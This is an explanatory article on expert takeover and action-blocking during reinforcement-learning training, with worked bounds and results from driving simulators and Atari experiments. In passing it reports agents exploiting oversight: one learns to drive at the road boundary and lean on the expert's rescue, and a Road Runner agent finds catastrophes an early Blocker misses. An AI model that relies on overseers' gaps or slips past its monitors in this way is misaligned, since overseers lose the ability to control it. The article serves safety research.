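# Expert takeover during an agent's training: what it can and cannot guarantee

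## How a takeover works and what it could guarantee

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns to act by trial and error. It tries an action, receives a numerical reward, and over many attempts shifts towards the actions that earned more. Outside a simulator, its errors can be harmful. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an industrial robot arm that might wreck itself or the factory, or hurt someone nearby, while learning a new assembly job.

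In an expert takeover, a person or another program watches every step of the agent's training and takes control when the agent is about to act badly. Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, start from the example of a driving lesson. The student drives while the instructor sits alongside with a second set of controls, takes over when a situation turns risky, and hands the car back afterwards. The student learns from their own driving and from seeing how the instructor gets out of trouble.

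An expert can also supervise an agent by rating its behaviour afterwards, but this does nothing for safety during the attempt. The expert can instead end the attempt immediately, but Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, object that the real world cannot be reset instantly. In a takeover, the expert's action replaces the agent's and the attempt continues. Researchers also call the expert a teacher, guardian or supervisor, and the agent a student or learner.

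### The basic quantities on a toy road

In a simple driving example, a car can be in the centre of the lane, at the edge, or in the ditch. At each step the driver either steers or drifts. Steering from the centre or the edge puts the car in the centre. Drifting moves it from the centre to the edge, or from the edge into the ditch, where it stays. Each step earns a reward of 1 if it ends in the centre, 0.9 if it ends at the edge, and 0 if it ends in the ditch. The instructor always steers, while the learner, at this stage, always drifts. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by a discount factor γ, here 0.9.

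| Term | Meaning | On the toy road |
|---|---|---|
| State, s | The situation the driver faces | Centre, edge or ditch |
| Action, a | What the driver does in one step | Steer or drift |
| Policy | The probability of each action in each state | Instructor: steer with probability 1. Learner: drift with probability 1 |
| Return, J | The expected sum of discounted rewards | Instructor, from the centre: 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 |
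| State value, V(s) | The expected return from s if a stated policy drives from there | Instructor, from the edge: 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 |
| Action value, Q(s,a) | The expected return from taking a in s, with the stated policy driving afterwards | Drift at the centre, then the instructor: 0.9 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.9 |
| Advantage, A(s,a) | Q(s,a) minus V(s) | Drift at the centre: −0.1. Drift at the edge: 0 − 10 = −10 |

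The last three quantities depend on a policy, and a superscript shows which one. The expert's policy is μ and the agent's is π, so Q^μ is the value of an action if the expert drives afterwards. Driving experiments commonly set γ to 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counts for 37 per cent of its full value.

### The joint policy

During training neither driver has the car to themselves. The behaviour that actually reaches the road is a joint policy, b. Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*, write it with a takeover rule T(s) that equals 1 in states where the expert takes control and 0 elsewhere:

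b(a|s) = T(s) · μ(a|s) + (1 − T(s)) · π(a|s)

Here μ(a|s) is the probability that the expert picks action a in state s, and π(a|s) is the same probability for the agent. The agent's term vanishes where T is 1, and the expert's term vanishes where T is 0. On the toy road, a sensible instructor sets T to 1 at the edge and 0 in the centre.

That rule looks only at the state. Peng and colleagues and Li and colleagues let it depend on the action that the agent proposes as well, so that T(s,a) equals 1 when the expert rejects a:

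b(a|s) = (1 − T(s,a)) · π(a|s) + G(s) · μ(a|s)

G(s) is the total probability that the agent proposes something the expert rejects. Suppose a somewhat better learner drifts at the edge only three times in ten. The expert rejects drifting, so G is 0.3, and the car steers with probability 0.7 + 0.3 = 1. The car behaves exactly as it would under the state-only rule, but the expert now intervenes on three in ten visits to the edge instead of all of them, and the learner makes the correction on the other seven.

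### Three different promises

A takeover scheme could guarantee training safety, meaning that little harm occurs while the agent learns. It could guarantee a good return for the joint policy, meaning that the agent and expert together perform the task well during training. It could also guarantee that the agent performs well once the expert is gone. A scheme can easily provide one of these guarantees without another. For example, a car that stays parked is perfectly safe but has a poor return.

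The size of the safety gain during training depends on whether violations are counted in total or per step. With a human expert supervising, Li and colleagues recorded about 30 safety violations over 30,000 training steps in a driving simulator. The unsupervised method that came closest in later tests caused about 2,768 over a million steps. That is roughly ninety times as many in total, but less than three times as many per step, so much of the gain came from shorter training. However, the million-step average makes the unsupervised method look safer, because it includes a long stretch in which the agent already drove fairly well.

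The toy road shows how the agent alone can fail while everything during training looks fine:

- With the instructor: centre, edge, takeover, centre, edge, takeover, and so on. The car never enters the ditch, and the return is 9.47 against the instructor's own 10.
- Without the instructor: centre, edge, ditch. The return is 0.9.

More training of the same kind may not help. At the edge, the instructor steers no matter what the learner proposes, so the rewards carry no information about the learner's choice there. In the centre, steering beats drifting by only 0.05 in the joint return, because the return for drifting already includes the instructor's rescue. Li and colleagues point out more generally that a value learned under shared control measures the joint policy and can mislead the agent about how well it would do alone.

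Experiments have shown this failure. When Peng and colleagues trained an agent with takeovers but removed the pressure to avoid them, it learned to drive straight at the road boundary. Tested without the expert, it reached its destination in none of the episodes, compared with 85 per cent for an agent trained with that pressure. Li and colleagues found the same with a human expert, with success rates of 0 per cent without the pressure and 83 per cent with it, although human time was limited and they ran some of these comparisons only once. Both groups tested the agent without its expert, since success during training would not have shown whether it could drive alone.

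### How small losses add up

Most guarantees about the return of a joint policy rest on one identity, the performance-difference lemma. The usual reference is Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*; *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) also credits Howard's work of 1960. For the joint policy and the expert it reads:

J(b) − J(μ) = the expected value of A^μ(s₀,a₀) + γ A^μ(s₁,a₁) + γ² A^μ(s₂,a₂) + …

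The states and actions on the right-hand side come from the joint policy's path, and the advantages are the expert's. The gap in return between two policies is therefore the discounted sum of one policy's advantages along the other's path.

The proof is short. On average, the advantage of a step equals the reward, plus γ times the value of the next state, minus the value of the present state. If we multiply the advantage at step t by γᵗ and add up all the steps, every state value after the first appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. This leaves the discounted rewards that the joint policy collects, which sum to J(b), minus the value of the starting state under the expert, which is J(μ).

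On the toy road, the joint policy drifts in the centre at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, with a penalty of 0.1 each time. The discounted penalties total 0.1 / (1 − 0.81) = 0.53, and subtracting this from 10 gives the earlier figure of 9.47. For the learner alone, the discounted sum is −0.1 + 0.9 × (−10) = −9.1, and adding 10 gives 0.9.

Steps under takeover drop out of the sum. The expert's advantages, averaged over the expert's own choices, are zero by definition, so only the steps that the expert leaves to the agent can open a gap. Suppose the takeover rule lets through no action that loses more than x by the expert's reckoning. The worst case is a loss of x at every step:

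x + γx + γ²x + … = x / (1 − γ)

At γ = 0.99 that is 100x. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the maximum discounted sum of rewards is 100, so at x = 0.1 the loss is at most a tenth of the maximum. At x = 1 the bound equals the maximum and guarantees nothing. A single action can also lose far more than one step's reward, as drifting at the edge does, and a takeover rule has to catch those rare large losses above all.

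The same identity applies to harm if a count of unsafe events replaces the reward. J is then the expected discounted number of unsafe events. Li and colleagues use the identity in this form.

### How far the agent's states drift from the joint policy's

The lemma compares the joint policy with the expert. For the quality of the agent alone, a different comparison matters: how closely the situations in the training data resemble those the agent will meet by itself. Write d_b for the share of discounted time that the joint policy spends in each state, and d_π for the same under the agent. Add up the absolute differences over all states, and the result lies between 0 (identical) and 2 (no overlap). Xue and colleagues prove that

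distance between d_b and d_π ≤ β · γ/(1 − γ) · D

D is the average disagreement between the expert and agent about what to do, on the same scale from 0 to 2, over the states the joint policy visits. The factor β is the share of that disagreement that occurs during takeovers. If the expert and agent disagree equally everywhere, β is the takeover rate. If there are no takeovers, β is zero and the joint policy is the agent's own.

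The bound builds on a lemma about imitation from *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* by Xu, Li and Yu (2019). They explain that a different decision now may lead to a different state at the next step, where the two policies may differ again, so the discrepancy accumulates. The factor γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 at γ = 0.99, accounts for this accumulation. The bound shrinks in proportion as takeovers become rarer.

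In practice the bound is loose, so it is more useful for showing the direction of the effect than its size. On the toy road the true distance is 1.62, but the bound is 8.5, more than four times the maximum possible distance. At γ = 0.99, if the expert and the agent disagree completely, the bound is below that maximum only when the expert controls less than about one step in a hundred. Xue and colleagues tuned their takeover thresholds to keep the average rate under 5 per cent, and at 5 per cent with complete disagreement the bound is 9.9.

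The corresponding bound on returns is even weaker. Xue and colleagues show that J(b) and J(π) differ by at most β · R/(1 − γ)² · D, where R is the largest possible reward. At γ = 0.99, the multiplier 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000, or 100 × 100. One factor of 100 comes from the drift in states, and the other comes from adding up rewards over the steps that follow.

A low β also doesn't prove that the agent is good, because β can fall just as easily when the expert becomes more tolerant as when the agent improves. If the expert never intervenes, the joint policy matches the learner's policy perfectly, even when the learner drives into a ditch.

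### How an expert can fall short

Everything so far assumes an expert who judges correctly and acts well and in time. If the expert relies on value estimates that can each be off by as much as δ, a comparison of two estimates can be off by 2δ. A rule that tolerates an apparent loss of ε may then allow a true loss of ε + 2δ, and at γ = 0.99 the estimate error alone can reduce the return by up to 200δ. Errors in the other direction cause needless takeovers.

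An expert may also drive badly. The human in Li and colleagues' experiments reached the destination in 98 per cent of episodes but averaged 0.16 collisions per episode. The expert's habits can also affect the agent. People rescue a car mostly by slowing it down, and the agents they trained were timid, slow and inclined to yield at junctions.

Even a skilled driver can be inattentive and take over late or not at all. On the toy road, if the instructor reacts one step late, the car is already in the ditch. Li and colleagues worry that frequent demands tire a person out, making the feedback late or wrong. A late takeover may also coincide with an action the agent was already taking to recover, so that the penalty is applied to the wrong action.

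A simple calculation puts bad actions and missed takeovers on one scale. Suppose that in every state the expert's own action is unsafe with probability at most u, and that an unsafe action by the agent slips past with probability at most m. Each step of the joint policy is then unsafe with probability at most u + m, and the expected discounted number of unsafe steps is at most (u + m)/(1 − γ). With both rates at one in a thousand and γ = 0.99, that is 0.2. Discounting flatters the figure, however, and over 30,000 training steps the same rates allow 60 unsafe steps. Li and colleagues prove a bound with these two rates and an extra term that grows with the range of actions the expert tolerates. (Their published formula squares the expert's error rate in that term, but the steps of their proof give it unsquared.)

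Requiring the condition to hold "in every state" is demanding, because an agent can lead the expert into states where the expert has little practice. The expert's error rate may be much higher there than in the states it would have chosen itself.

Finally, the expert leaves. A human instructor teaches the agent so that it can eventually act alone. An automatic expert may have to leave because it depends on heavy computation that only the training site can provide. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, observe that some control methods never let the agent learn to be safe by itself, which may rule them out when that computation is unavailable after training.

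### Who drives afterwards

An action's value depends on the actions that follow it. Q^μ is the value if the expert chooses those later actions, and the optimal action value, Q*, is the value if they are the best possible. The two are the same for the flawless instructor on the toy road, but they generally differ for a real expert.

A different instructor drives perfectly in the centre but panics at the edge and ends up in the ditch half the time. Under this instructor, the value of the edge falls from 10 to 5. Drifting in the centre still has Q* = 9.9, but its Q^μ is now 0.9 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.4. With a tolerance of 1, the instructor takes over when an action looks worse than the alternative by more than 1. If the instructor judges by optimal values, drifting loses only 0.1, so the instructor allows it, then has to take over at the edge and panics. The joint return is 2.27. If the instructor judges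 by their own values, drifting loses 4.6, so they take over while the car is still in the centre, and the return is 10.

Using the expert's own values to decide when to take over also has a drawback, because it judges the learner's situation by what the expert could do in it. A learner who could easily recover from the edge would lose the chance to show it, because this instructor could not recover from there.

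The performance-difference lemma quantifies the trade-off between using the expert's value function, Q^μ, and the optimal one, Q*. With Q^μ, steps under takeover add nothing on average to the performance gap between the joint policy and the expert, and a small tolerated loss ensures that the joint policy does nearly as well as the expert, regardless of the expert's quality. Using Q* compares the joint policy with the best possible policy, which is a more attractive standard, but every mistake the expert makes during a takeover then counts in full. A guarantee in terms of optimal values therefore needs a further assumption about how well the expert acts.

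## Forbidding actions with an approximate value function

An expert who can judge actions but cannot perform them well can still protect an agent by forbidding the worst ones. Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) study this arrangement in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. Because the expert never acts in the agent's place, a guarantee in terms of optimal values depends on how accurately the expert estimates those values rather than on how well the expert acts.

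### A program between agent and environment

An agent normally receives a state and a reward and returns an action. Abel and colleagues put in its place a protocol program that has the same inputs and outputs but can query both the agent and a human before it returns an action. The program can change the action sent to the environment and the state and reward sent to the agent. Several familiar methods are special cases. In reward shaping, a common way to steer an agent's learning, the program adds to the reward. In simulation training, it gives the agent states and rewards from a simulator until the human judges the agent ready.

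The program treats the agent and the environment as black boxes because researchers who face a hard problem tend to try many learning algorithms, and adapting an advice scheme to each one takes a lot of work. But this also means the agent cannot ask the human useful questions, and the human cannot fit the advice to what the agent already knows.

To forbid actions, the program works as follows:

1. The agent proposes an action.
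2. If the action is forbidden in the current state, the program withholds it from the environment, gives the agent a low reward and the same state again, and asks for another action.
3. Once the agent proposes a permitted action, the program passes it on.

Abel and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid in which the goal gives a reward of 1, lava pits give −200 and all other squares give 0. When the agent tries to step into lava, the human blocks the move. The agent stays on the same square, receives a reward of −200 or less, and cannot tell whether the human or the environment was responsible.

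The reward for a blocked attempt, r, has to be low enough that the agent gains nothing from being blocked. An agent that proposes one forbidden action and then behaves optimally collects r + γV\*(s), where V\*(s) is the value of the state under optimal play. If it behaves optimally from the start, it collects V\*(s). Being blocked therefore lowers the agent's return whenever r is below (1 − γ)V\*(s). On the toy road, where V\* is 10 and γ is 0.9, r must be below 1. In a task where every step has a negative reward, V\* is negative, and an agent that received zero for blocked attempts would get a higher return by being blocked forever.

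No forbidden action reaches the environment, however the agent behaves. But in the talk *Modular (“agent-agnostic”) Human-in-the-loop RL*, Evans, one of the paper's four authors, warns that the agent is not guaranteed to learn to stop proposing such actions. ε-greedy algorithms, for example, would keep trying them because they pick a random action on a fixed share of steps. The program therefore stores each blocked action and blocks it automatically from then on. In a small grid, the human can leave once the agent has tried every catastrophic action once, but the program has to keep running. For larger tasks, Abel and colleagues propose training a classifier on the human's decisions, an approach later researchers tried in Atari games.

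The protocol also assumes that the environment pauses while the agent reconsiders. This is true of a board game, but a moving car needs something to control it in the meantime. If an automatic brake does this, the scheme has become a takeover. Abel and colleagues point out that momentum creates a related difficulty, because a slow car can brake at the last second, but with a fast one the human has to recognise the danger well before the crash. Judging actions by their long-run value helps in principle, since the value of accelerating towards a wall already includes the crash.

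### Two experiments with a perfect blocker

Abel and colleagues tested the protocol on two simple simulated tasks, with a program in the human's role. The first was Catcher, a simplified version of the video game Pong in which the agent controls a paddle. Catcher has no catastrophes, so they added a speed limit and a large penalty for exceeding it. Some agents learned from the penalty alone. For the others, the program blocked any action that would break the limit. All the agents used the same open-source implementation of Trust Region Policy Optimization, then a leading learning algorithm.

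Over 16 trials, the blocked agents did much better early on. After 400,000 actions the unblocked agents had nearly caught up, but their total return over the period was around five times worse. Much of this gap follows from the design, since a blocked agent can never break the speed limit. The more informative result is that the blocked agents learned well even though their attempts to speed up sometimes had no effect, for no reason they could observe.

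The other task was Taxi, in which the agent drives to a passenger, picks them up and drops them off at their destination. Abel and colleagues used a 10 × 10 grid with one passenger. Whenever the agent tried to drop the passenger off in the wrong place, the program blocked the action and returned a reward of −0.01. This was meant to speed up learning, because the agent no longer had to explore situations in which the passenger is stranded. Blocking substantially raised the total reward of Q-learning, a basic algorithm that estimates action values by trial and error. The improvement was larger for R-MAX, which explores by assuming that anything unfamiliar is highly rewarding, and which effectively solved the task after a small number of episodes with blocking.

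In both tasks the program could identify bad actions with certainty. It could read the paddle's speed from the game state, and dropping a passenger in the wrong place never helps. The paper's main theoretical result covers an expert with only a rough estimate of each action's value, but neither experiment tested that case.

### The pruning theorem

Suppose the expert has an estimate Q̂(s,a) of every optimal action value Q\*(s,a), and no estimate is off by more than δ (written β by Abel and colleagues). In each state, the program keeps every action whose estimate is within 2δ of the highest estimate and forbids the rest. Abel and colleagues show that this rule never forbids an optimal action, and that no action it keeps is more than 4δ worse than the optimal one.

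Take any state, and let a\* be the optimal action there and â the action that looks best. To see that the rule keeps a\*:

Q̂(a\*) ≥ Q\*(a\*) − δ ≥ Q\*(â) − δ ≥ Q̂(â) − 2δ

The middle step holds because no action has a higher true value than a\*, and the other two steps follow from the error bound. The estimated value of a\* is therefore at most 2δ below that of â, so the rule allows a\*.

Now let a be any action that the rule keeps:

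Q\*(a) ≥ Q̂(a) − δ ≥ Q̂(â) − 3δ ≥ Q̂(a\*) − 3δ ≥ Q\*(a\*) − 4δ

The second step applies the rule, and the third holds because â has the highest estimate. An action can be 4δ worse than a\* and still be allowed if the expert underrates a\* by δ and overrates that action by δ.

A tolerance below 2δ would be unsafe, since the better of two nearly equal actions can look almost 2δ worse. Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour (2006) apply the same logic to an agent that estimates values from its own experience. Their algorithm drops an action only when its highest plausible value is below the lowest plausible value of the best alternative. If every estimate has a margin of δ on either side, this is the 2δ rule. In their algorithm, the margins shrink as data comes in, so the agent can rule out more actions.

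Even a crude estimate is enough to prevent a large catastrophe. In the lava grid, if an attempt ends at the goal, stepping into a pit is at least 199 worse than the best alternative. The rule is certain to forbid that step as long as 4δ is below 199, so the expert's estimates could be off by as much as 49.

### One bad decision or a bad policy

Abel and colleagues also state the stronger result that the value of the agent's policy is always at least V\*(s) − 4δ. Their proof doesn't establish this, because it compares single actions by Q\*, which assumes optimal play from the next step on. The bound holds for an agent that makes one poor choice and then plays optimally, but not for one that keeps making poor choices. There seems to be no published correction, and the following counterexample does not come from the literature.

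There is one state with two actions, A and B. The discount factor γ is 0.99 and the estimate error δ is 0.1.

| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward per step | 1 | 0.6 |
| True value, Q\* | 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100 | 0.6 + 0.99 × 100 = 99.6 |
| Expert's estimate | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| Return if the agent always takes it | 100 | 60 |

Both estimates are within 0.1 of the truth. B's estimate is 0.2 below A's, which equals 2δ, so the rule keeps B. An agent that always takes B earns 60, a loss of 40, while the formula allows a loss of at most 0.4. The value of 99.6 for B is correct, but it includes 99 points that the agent earns only if it switches to A on the next step.

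The performance-difference lemma gives the right bound when the best possible policy takes the place of the expert. An agent that loses up to 4δ at every step can lose up to 4δ/(1 − γ) in total. In the example this is 0.4 / 0.01 = 40, which equals the actual loss, so no tighter general bound is possible. The closest published result is in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, where Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020) study software that offers a doctor several treatments of nearly equal value. They prove that if no offered action is more than x below optimal, the whole policy loses at most x/(1 − γ). They also warn against judging the offered actions by Q\* alone, for the same reason that B looks good. Evans's talk gives only the version for single actions, which is correct.

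With γ at 0.99, limiting the total loss to 0.4 would require an estimate error of at most 0.001, a hundred times smaller than in the example. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the bound guarantees nothing once δ reaches 0.25. But the actual loss is often far smaller than the bound. On the toy road with δ = 1, the rule always forbids drifting at the edge, which loses 10. A learner who drifts whenever the program allows it loses 0.53, while the bound is 40.

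An agent can also fail a task completely while losing little return. Singh and Yee, in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* (1994), warn about this in tasks where the only reward comes from reaching a goal. If reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and the goal is 30 steps away, its discounted value at γ = 0.9 is about 0.04. With an estimate error of 0.02, the rule may allow actions that are 0.08 below optimal, which is more than the agent could gain by reaching the goal.

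One remedy is to judge a set of permitted actions by the worst choices that an agent could make from it at every step. Milani Fard and Pineau (2014), in *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes*, do this for settings where the true optimal values are available. Suppose a designer will accept a return that is a fraction x below optimal. Their conservative rule keeps an action only if

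reward + γ × (1 − x) × V\*(next state) ≥ (1 − x) × V\*(s)

The left-hand side is the return from taking the action if later choices lose as much as the rule permits. For action B with x = 0.05, it is 0.6 + 0.99 × 95 = 94.65, which is slightly below the required 95, so the rule forbids B. A rule that only required Q\* to be at least 95 would allow B, whose Q\* is 99.6. The conservative rule allows B only when x is at least 0.4, which means the designer would accept a return as low as 60.

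The conservative rule can forbid more actions than necessary, but adding back those that look harmless is risky, because whether one action is safe to permit depends on which others are permitted. Milani Fard and Pineau give an example with two sets of permitted actions, each of which keeps the return within 5 per cent of optimal. An agent that may choose from both sets can lose more than 5 per cent, because small losses in different states add up.

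### Obeying the estimate or only pruning with it

If the expert's estimates are good enough to forbid actions, the agent could instead take the action with the highest estimated value. Singh and Yee showed that this loses at most 2δ/(1 − γ), half the worst case for pruning, because the true value of the chosen action is at most 2δ below that of the best action. The bound is slightly lower if the expert estimates the values of states instead of actions and knows the rewards and the effects of each action. For this case, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives a multiplier of 2γ/(1 − γ), which is 198 at γ = 0.99 instead of 200.

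These losses can build up over time. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) describes a task in which a program writes a sequence one symbol at a time, favouring symbols with a high estimated value. A small error in the estimates leads to a loss that grows in proportion to the sequence's length.

Obeying the expert has a lower worst-case loss, but it can prevent the agent from ever taking the best action. Suppose B now gives a reward of 0.81 per step, so its true value is 99.81, and the expert overrates it at 99.91. A still gives a reward of 1, and the expert still rates it at 99.9. An agent that obeys takes B forever. The pruning rule keeps both actions available, so an agent that learns from the rewards can discover that A is better.

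| Return with δ = 0.1, γ = 0.99 | B pays 0.6, estimate 99.7 | B pays 0.81, estimate 99.91 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent obeys the estimate | 100 | 81 |
| The rule prunes, and the agent always takes B | 60 | 81 |
| The rule prunes, and the agent learns to take A | 100 | 100 |

So the choice depends mostly on the agent. Pruning makes sense if the agent is likely to become better than the expert's estimates. If it isn't, obeying is safer, and there is little point in training the agent.

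Something similar holds when a person makes the final choice. Milani Fard and Pineau tested people on a web navigation task and found that people given hints from a set of near-optimal actions did better than people without hints or the computer alone.

Pruning can also limit how much unreliable rewards affect the final decision. *Pruning the Way to Reliable Policies* (2023), a study of treatment decisions in critical care, uses noisy intermediate rewards only to narrow down the available actions, then chooses among the remaining ones using the main reward alone. The noisy rewards can still lead the algorithm to discard the best treatment, but they cannot affect how it ranks the treatments that are left.

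### When the error is larger than the designer thinks

The pruning rule needs a number for δ, and the designer may get it wrong. Suppose the designer believes that the error is at most d and keeps every action within 2d of the best-looking one. If d is smaller than the true δ, the rule may forbid a\*. It does so only when Q̂(a\*) is more than 2d below Q̂(â), and then

Q\*(â) ≥ Q̂(â) − δ > Q̂(a\*) + 2d − δ ≥ Q\*(a\*) − 2(δ − d)

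The best-looking action, which the rule always keeps, is therefore less than 2(δ − d) worse than the forbidden optimum. At the other extreme, the worst action that the rule keeps can be 2d + 2δ below optimal. Dividing by 1 − γ gives the limits for a whole policy. With a true error of 0.1 and γ = 0.99, they are:

| Believed error, d | Most that the best permitted policy can lose | Most that the worst permitted policy can lose |
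|---|---|---|
| 0 (obey the estimate) | 20 | 20 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 30 |
| 0.1 (correct) | 0 | 40 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 60 |

Underestimating the error in the expert's values can cause a loss that no training will remove, whereas overestimating it leaves the agent free to make worse mistakes that good training can still overcome. Suppose action B gives a reward of 0.91 per step, so that its true value is 99.91, and the expert rates B at 100.01 and A at 99.9. A designer who believes that the error is at most 0.05 forbids A, because its rating is 0.11 lower than B's. The agent's return is then at most 91. Training does not reveal the mistake, because A is never executed in the environment and each attempt at it brings a low reward that makes it look terrible.

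*Provably Efficient Reward Transfer in Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes a method that reuses knowledge from earlier tasks. The method forbids an action if the upper bound on its value is below another action's lower bound. This preserves the optimal policies, again provided that the initial bounds are correct.

A designer cannot check δ directly without knowing the optimal values, which would make the estimates unnecessary. Singh and Yee describe an indirect check of whether the estimates are consistent with one another. The value of a state should equal the reward for the best action plus γ times the value of the next state. If the two sides differ by at most Δ in every state, the estimates are within Δ/(1 − γ) of the optimal values. To guarantee an error below 0.1 at γ = 0.99, a designer has to get the differences below 0.001. The check also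 requires a model of the environment, or enough experience to approximate one, so it does not help much in checking a person's rough judgement.

δ is the largest error anywhere, so it can be large even when the average error is small. Suppose an expert in the lava grid has overlooked one pit, but its other estimates are all accurate to within 0.01. Its estimate for stepping into that pit is about 200 too high, so the true δ is about 200. A tolerance of 2δ would then be about 400, which is wider than the range of values in the grid, so the rule would forbid nothing. If the designer instead assumes that δ is 0.01, the program blocks every step into the other pits but may let the agent walk into the one the expert missed.

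## A human blocking catastrophes in Atari games

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) trained a classifier on a person's blocking decisions in three Atari games, which were then a standard testbed for reinforcement learning. They asked whether an agent could learn each game without a single catastrophe. They define a catastrophe as anything the human overseer finds unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. For example, a car that is learning to drive may go too slowly, but it may not hit a pedestrian. The human only has to decide whether to block an action, whereas the pruning theorem requires an estimate of every action's value.

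An agent that learns purely by trial and error cannot meet this standard by itself, because it has no reason to avoid a catastrophic action until it has tried that action or a similar one.

### From the human to the Blocker

The experiment had three phases:

1. **Human oversight, about 4.5 hours.** A new agent plays the game at reduced speed while a person watches every frame. When the agent proposes a catastrophic action, the person blocks it, a safe action goes to the game instead, and the agent receives a penalty in place of the reward. A program records each proposed action and whether the person blocked it.
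2. **Training the Blocker.** The game pauses while the researchers train a neural network, the Blocker, to predict from the screen image and the proposed action whether the human would block it.
3. **Blocker oversight, 12 to 24 hours.** The human leaves, the game returns to full speed, and the Blocker makes the decisions.

Saunders and Sastry themselves watched the agent play. The Blocker gives each action a danger score and blocks actions that score above a threshold. Missing a catastrophe is much worse than blocking a harmless action, so the threshold can start very low and rise until the agent can learn the game.

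Supervision continues after the human leaves because the Blocker stays in place permanently. The scheme is therefore designed for safety during training and a good return from the joint policy, and it guarantees nothing about the agent alone.

### Catastrophes that are avoidable at the last moment

Nothing that happens in an Atari game is really catastrophic, so the researchers chose one outcome in each game to count as a catastrophe:

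| Game | Catastrophe | What followed a block | Catastrophes under the Blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle comes close to the bottom of the screen | The paddle moved up | None |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | The agent's move went ahead without the shot | None |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on Level 1 | The agent had to choose again | 0.0001 deaths per frame |

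The first two games used true takeovers, in which a fixed rule chose the safe action. Road Runner used the method of Abel and colleagues, in which the agent keeps proposing actions until one is allowed. The Blocker never blocked the action with the lowest danger score, so that the agent always had at least one action it could take.

The researchers chose only catastrophes that a player can avoid just before they happen. In Pong, for example, a paddle about to enter the forbidden zone can still move up. A lost point, however, may be decided by a mistake made hundreds of frames earlier. An overseer would have to play well to prevent lost points, but only has to recognise when the paddle is about to enter the zone to guard it. The results therefore provide little evidence about dangers that build up over time.

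*Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) extended the Atari scheme to dangers that an agent must act early to avoid. The program learns a model of how the environment responds to actions. Before each real action, it simulates several steps ahead, and a group of four Blockers rates the danger of each simulated state. If the danger is too high at any step, a planner takes over and searches for a safer course. In one test task, a puck accelerates too weakly to avoid an obstacle at the last moment. Across five simulated control tasks, the method learned faster and caused fewer catastrophes than the comparison methods, including a version of the Atari scheme. It also differed from that version in its penalties and in how the agent explored, so looking ahead may not explain all of the improvement. The lookahead also depends on the learned model, which may be wrong about dangerous regions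 that the agent has rarely visited.

### What happened in the three games

An agent without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. When the human and then the Blocker oversaw them, the agents in Pong and Space Invaders caused none and still learned to play well. Blocking changes how the game responds to the agent's choices, which could have made learning harder, but Saunders and colleagues saw no sign of this.

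The Pong Blocker also stopped every catastrophe by agents it had not been trained on. These agents had different designs and learning algorithms, and the researchers had previously rewarded one of them for entering the forbidden zone. This is good evidence that the Blocker had learned the concept of a catastrophe and not just one agent's habits. But the concept was very simple, since it depended only on the paddle's position and the direction of its next move.

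In Road Runner, oversight cut the death rate by a factor of 50, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, which still amounts to about a thousand deaths over ten million frames. The agent found ways to die that an early Blocker did not detect. Correcting mistakes in the human labels took 20 minutes and cut the rate from 0.002 to the final 0.0001.

### Penalties without blocking

Blocking would be unnecessary if a large penalty taught the agent to avoid catastrophes after a few mistakes. To test this, the researchers trained a comparison agent that had the same human protection at first. Afterwards, it was penalized for catastrophic actions but no longer blocked from taking them. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn in an episode, so causing a catastrophe could never increase its total reward. In Space Invaders, the learning algorithm limited all rewards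 to between −1 and 1, which made such a penalty impossible.

The comparison agent caused far fewer catastrophes than an agent without oversight, but its catastrophe rate did not appear to be falling to zero in any of the games. There were two likely explanations. The agent chose its actions partly at random, so it might have picked a catastrophic one by chance. It might also have forgotten what it had learned, since neural networks are prone to catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data overwrites what they learned from old data. An agent that has learned to stay out of the forbidden zone gets no more experience of it, so it can gradually forget to avoid the zone and enter it again.

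To separate the two explanations, the researchers counted how often the blocked Pong agent attempted a catastrophe, since these attempts would have succeeded without the Blocker. They tested it with and without randomness, and with learning switched on and off:

| Attempted catastrophes per episode | Random choice among actions | Always the most probable action |
|---|---|---|
| Learning continues | 0.012 | 0.079 |
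| Learning switched off | 0.003 | 0 |

Removing the randomness alone raised the rate of attempts. Switching off learning cut the rate to a quarter, and doing both reduced it to zero. Forgetting therefore seems to be the main cause, although randomness accounts for some of the attempts. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, its probability of taking a catastrophic action kept changing, ranging from one in a billion to 0.3. The researchers ran this test only in Pong, so forgetting is a less certain explanation for the other two games.

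The Blocker has to stay in place while the agent is still learning. The agent may go a long time without attempting anything dangerous and then start again just because its behavior is still changing.

### What an example of danger costs

The human has to watch until the Blocker has seen enough catastrophic actions to recognise them. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time as

human time = time per observation × observations per catastrophic one × catastrophic examples needed

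In Pong, the human took 0.8 seconds per observation. One observation in 166 was catastrophic, and the Blocker needed 120 catastrophic examples. The total human time is 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

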